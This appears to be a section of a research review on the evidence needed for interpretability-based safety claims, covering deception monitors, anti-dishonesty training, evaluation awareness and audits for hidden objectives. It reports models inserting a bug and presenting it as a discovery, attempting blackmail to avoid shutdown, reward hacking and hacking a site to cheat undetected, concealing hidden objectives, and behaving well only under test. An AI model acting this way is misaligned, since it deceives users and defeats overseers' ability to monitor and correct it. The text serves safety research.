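Few safety claims need all eight of these tests. A monitor can work even if nobody knows whether the model uses the monitored information. We also don't need to know what an intervention changes inside the model for it to work. Claims about why a model acted, or about what it lacks, require more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common error |
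|---|---|---|
| "This monitor flags deception" | Accurate readings under deployment conditions, including the false-alarm rate | Relying on a balanced test set, or on evidence of influence |
| "This intervention prevents the behaviour" | Less of the behaviour wherever the model will run, and acceptable side effects | Testing in one setting and assuming the rest |
| "The model acted because it thought it was being tested" | Evidence that the model encoded this and that the content changed what it did | Treating a readout as a reason |
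| "The model has no hidden plan" | Evidence that the method would have found one | Treating an empty readout as proof of absence |

### Monitors that flag deception

A monitor's readings have to match what the model does, but they don't have to come from something the model uses. In the three-number network, A has no effect on the output but equals z on every input, so it would be a perfect monitor for z. B has the largest gradient but would be useless as a monitor. Evidence that a direction influences behaviour is therefore little evidence of how well it works as a monitor, and a probe may still be a good detector even if it steers the model badly.

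A monitor's usefulness also depends on how rare deception is. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If half of the test responses are deceptive, 99 per cent of its flags are correct. But if one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones, and the monitor flags 95 of those along with 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its flags are correct. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it summarises performance over all possible thresholds, while a monitor in use has one threshold, which must produce very few false alarms.

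A monitor with many false alarms can still be worth running if following up on each flag takes little effort. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitoring that triggers automated safeguards or human review. If a slower second check cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms in the example and kept all the real cases, about half of the remaining flags would be correct.

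Some false alarms arise because a monitor detects the right word for the wrong reason. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "fake" appears in J-lens readouts from very different situations:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading an invented scenario that tested whether it would commit blackmail.
- Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that an auditor had fabricated.
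- Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some code and was about to insert one and present it as a discovery.
- A model that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks was starting to answer an ordinary request for code.

The inserted bug is the only case in which "fake" clearly refers to something deceptive the model was doing. A monitor that searched for the word would flag all four cases.

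"Fictional" has a similar problem as a sign of evaluation awareness. It often ranked high when Sonnet 4.5 was about to answer as a character other than Claude, so a monitor based on it would flag ordinary role-play. Mentioning a concept in the prompt could also raise it in the readouts almost as much as telling the model to concentrate on it. In another audit, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. "Hiding" appeared in the readouts before the tool had returned anything, when the model had nothing to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to a system prompt that described tool calls as private.

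Even a correct reading may not predict what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no obvious right answer, then made it begin its reply by choosing the one it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readouts, much more strongly than when the forced choice matched the model's preference. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model then argued for the option it had rejected, and it almost never backtracked.

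A monitor that reads activations should also do better than one that reads only the text, because reading only the text usually takes less compute. In an informal test posted in reply to Nanda's review, a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.746 at detecting whether the model had silently followed a hint. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. This result doesn't establish that the J-lens picked up something the text did not contain, though it may have.

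Probes for reward hacking are similar to deception monitors, although a model can exploit a badly written test without hiding it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time at scale. It cites a recent case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation undetected. Such a signal is enough for monitoring, but the title's stronger claim that models "know" requires evidence about how the model uses the signal.

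Developers can estimate a monitor's false alarm rate by running it on real traffic where the target should be absent. Anthropic did this for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. The descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 26 per cent of the time on a coding benchmark but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations, so the benchmark result is hard to explain as noise.

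Conditions can also change from those in the test after a monitor goes into use. New users bring new kinds of request, and a new version of the model may encode the same concept differently. A readout can stop tracking behaviour when developers train a model against it.

Anthropic already uses activation monitors in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of these monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The main alternative is to read a model's outputs and written reasoning, which Lindsey expects to become less informative as models reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor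 than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An unreliable monitor can still help as a second check if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a text monitor misses 20 per cent of bad actions and an activation monitor misses 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 6 per cent of bad actions get past both. If the activation monitor misses everything the text monitor misses, 20 per cent still get past both. Developers therefore need to test the two together, particularly on cases where the model's written reasoning looks innocent.

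### Interventions that prevent a behaviour

To claim that an intervention prevents a behaviour, a developer needs to show that the behaviour becomes rarer under the conditions of use and that the side effects are acceptable. The developer does not strictly need to know what the intervention changes inside the model, but knowing this helps predict whether the effect will carry over to new conditions. For example, the effect of Gao and colleagues' steering vectors weakened or reversed when the answer letters changed meaning.

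Gurnee and colleagues studied a model whose safety training had this kind of limited effect. Researchers had first trained the model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. During the reinforcement learning, it learned to cheat often and became misaligned more broadly. After later safety training, the model behaved well on chat-like evaluations but was still misaligned when it worked as a coding agent.

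The J-lens readouts showed a similar split between coding prompts and other prompts. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common at the start of the misaligned model's response and almost absent in a baseline model. Safety training made these words less common but did not remove them. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no such signal at any stage of training. A developer who had tested only on chat, with or without the lens, might have concluded that the safety training had worked.

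These words were already common after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect what it had read about rather than what it was about to do. This makes the readout a poor measure of whether an intervention has prevented cheating. To measure that, the developer has to count how often the model cheats.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested their own intervention, counterfactual reflection training, on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took 10,000 transcripts of the model at work, cut each one off partway through, and added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. They then trained the model to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out principles for Claude. They trained it only on these reflections and never asked for one in the later tests.

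In one test, the model had to summarise a transcript in which an agent had inserted a bug and could pass it off as a discovery. In the other, the system prompt gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. A language model graded the answers from 0 (openly admitting or disclosing the deception) to 1 (fully taking part in it). The researchers repeated both tests after ablating the J-lens vectors of words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent during training.

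| Test | Model | Dishonesty score | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inserted bug | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instruction | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The scores before ablation are enough to show that the training reduced dishonesty on these tests, and the ablation results are evidence about how it did so. In the bug test, ablation undid most of the improvement but left the original model's score unchanged, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the loss. In the hidden-instruction test, ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's score by 0.10, so some of the 0.18 rise may be unrelated to what the training added.

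Side effects depend on how an intervention achieves its result. In the hidden-instruction test, almost all the improvement came from responses that refused the instruction and told the user about it. The model might also reveal legitimate confidential instructions, which is an obvious side effect to check for. General benchmarks would probably miss this, just as those in Raj's steering experiments could miss damage to fluency.

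A claim that something "prevents" a behaviour is also hard to support when the behaviour is rare. In the blackmail scenario discussed next, the unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. If the true rate were 1.7 per cent, 180 independent runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no attempts. That rate would produce about 17,000 attempts in a million similar situations.

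### Evaluation awareness as a reason for good behaviour

Suppose a model behaves well in a test and its readouts contain "fake" and "fictional". The explanation that it behaved well because it represented the situation as a test is a claim about used content. It is true only if the model encoded something specifically about being tested, removing that content would have changed its behaviour, and the change would have come from losing the content and not from some other effect of the removal. The readouts alone do not establish these conditions.

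Gurnee and colleagues tested the claim on Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known scenario. An AI assistant reading a company's emails discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared in the readouts as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared when it reached the shutdown plan. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

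The researchers chose 28 tokens that suggested the scenario was artificial, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark", "simulation" and "testing". Each had appeared among the top 20 readouts somewhere in six versions of the scenario. The researchers ablated the J-lens vectors of these tokens at every position throughout the workspace layers, and ran each version 30 times with and without the ablation.

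| Result over 180 runs | No ablation | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning mentioned a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 | 13 (7%) |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the ablation made no difference and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated group about once in 10,000 times. The runs come from six versions of one scenario, so they are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

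The result also limits how much evaluation awareness can explain. With the awareness vectors ablated, the model still didn't attempt blackmail in 167 of 180 runs, usually reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever the circumstances. Saying that Sonnet 4.5 refused because it recognised a test would therefore be misleading. The ablation raised the average rate of blackmail by 7 percentage points, but this average can't identify which of the original refusals depended on the vectors.

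Nanda's main objection is that the ablation may have worked by keeping certain words out of the model's written reasoning, without removing any underlying recognition of the test. Ablating the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that has written that the situation is clearly a test will probably behave differently from one that hasn't. Nanda suspects that banning these words from the output would also have greatly reduced mentions of testing.

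Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even when it did not mention a test. The published rates roughly imply that 52 of the 180 unmodified runs did not mention a test. With the ablation, about 175 did not, and at most 13 of those, or 7.4 per cent, included attempted blackmail. If the failure to mention a test fully explained the blackmail, the 52 unmodified runs should have had a similar rate, which would give about four attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but not decisively, because runs in which the unmodified model did not mention a test may differ in other ways from runs in which the ablation stopped it from doing so.

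Several further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- Ban the 28 tokens from the output but leave the activations alone. If blackmail rises just as much, the words in the written reasoning are enough to explain the effect.
- Ablate the vectors only while the model reads the prompt, so that it can still write that the situation is a test.
- Ablate other J-lens vectors that are just as active in the same prompts but have nothing to do with testing. If blackmail rises as much, general disruption explains the effect.
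- Add the awareness vectors to a scenario in which the model does misbehave. If it uses them as information about being tested, it should misbehave less.

A fair control with unrelated vectors has to remove about as much of the activation as the ablation it is compared with, or disturb unrelated predictions about as much, as Raj's third kind of random vector did. Most J-lens vectors are barely active on any given prompt, so ablating 28 random ones would remove almost nothing and could easily have no effect. Even a perfectly matched control would not answer Nanda's objection, because the model can still write "this is a test" when the vectors for 28 unrelated words are ablated. A difference between the two ablations could therefore still come from the written reasoning.

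The choice of words is another problem, because "fake", "sham" and the fragment "fals" relate to falsehood in general as well as to tests. Ablating their vectors might have weakened the model's grasp of dishonesty, and perhaps of what is wrong with blackmail. The reasoning examples Gurnee and colleagues give fit their own explanation better, because the ablated model treated the shutdown as real. A control that ablated only the vectors for more specific words, such as "benchmark" and "simulation", could test this directly.

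Anthropic includes this kind of experiment in its pre-release model assessments. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the company looks for signs in the activations that a model has recognised a test without saying so, then studies the effect of suppressing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to find unspoken evaluation awareness during the audit of Opus 4.6, and checked their case studies with other methods.

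The fabricated search results show how much harder it is to establish a model's reason for an answer than to find a readout. An auditor told Opus 4.5 to look up whatever interested it, and it chose interpretability research. It received fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model ignored them and described interpretability progress that it had made up. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" at the tokens of the search results, which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions or false information in its input.

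Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this recognition led the model to leave the results out. That is plausible, but the readout alone cannot show it. Testing it would require ablating the recognition and checking whether the model then reported the results. The recognition also does not explain why the model invented progress. Nanda was impressed by this case because the readout suggested an explanation that a reader of the transcript could easily have missed. Nanda regards the J-lens as more useful for producing such hypotheses than for confirming them.

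If evaluation awareness contributes to good behaviour, test results make a model look safer than it will be in use. This problem may be growing, since Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Ablating awareness is one way to estimate the effect, but it puts the model in an unusual state, which more realistic tests avoid. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes research in which replaying real conversations and simulating deployment measured misbehaviour more accurately.

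### The absence of a hidden plan

A search that finds no hidden plan is good evidence only if it would probably have found one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden plan, and a method never reports a plan that isn't there. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2 per cent if the method finds 80 per cent of real plans, but only to about 8 per cent if it finds 20 per cent of them. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which nobody can measure on the model in question.

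Researchers estimate it by planting objectives in models and trying to find them. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this from users. For example, the model tended to add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher. At the start of the model's answers, the J-lens consistently ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a baseline model without the objective.

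The logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model. An auditor who searched for these words with only the logit lens would have found nothing wrong with a model that had a hidden objective.

The J-lens's success is encouraging, but an audit of an ordinary model would be harder. The researchers already knew which two words to count, but an auditor would have to notice them among more frequent readouts such as "chat" and "assistant". Nanda suspects that heavy training on one narrow subject makes that subject unusually prominent inside the model. A plan that developed gradually during normal training might leave a weaker trace.

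Tests of whole audits come closer to real conditions, because the auditor has to find the problem without being told what it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs to AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents without NLAs and could succeed without access to the model's training data. In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release audits on models trained to sabotage the company overtly, and reported that the audits could catch such a model. This is a useful minimum requirement, but it is weaker evidence that the audits would catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

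Gurnee and colleagues give several reasons why monitoring the J-space would not be enough, even with a better lens. They do not claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through it. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a Spanish passage or keep to a line width without relying on the matching J-lens vectors, and a misaligned behaviour might become just as automatic with enough practice. The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will involve the J-space, so an auditor cannot know in advance whether a given kind of plan would appear there.

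One-word labels are of limited use here too, because an abstract plan might be spread over many tokens, none of which looks suspicious. Even if "shutdown", "leverage" and "executive" all appeared, they could be part of a plan for blackmail or of a summary of someone else's plan.

ZURB's *you can see inside the model now you still cant trust it* reports a similar warning from Tom McGrath of Goodfire that something may be present even if the lens does not show it, and that auditing needs more of a guarantee. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the safety risks of interpretability itself.

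The evidence supports a narrower claim, in which the auditor names the methods and the range of prompts, gives the share of each kind of planted objective that those methods found in similar models, and reports that they found none in this one. The claim is stronger if the similar models had learned to conceal some of the planted objectives, and if one team planted the objectives and another searched for them.

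Models' behavior outside an audit can also change the assessment. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.
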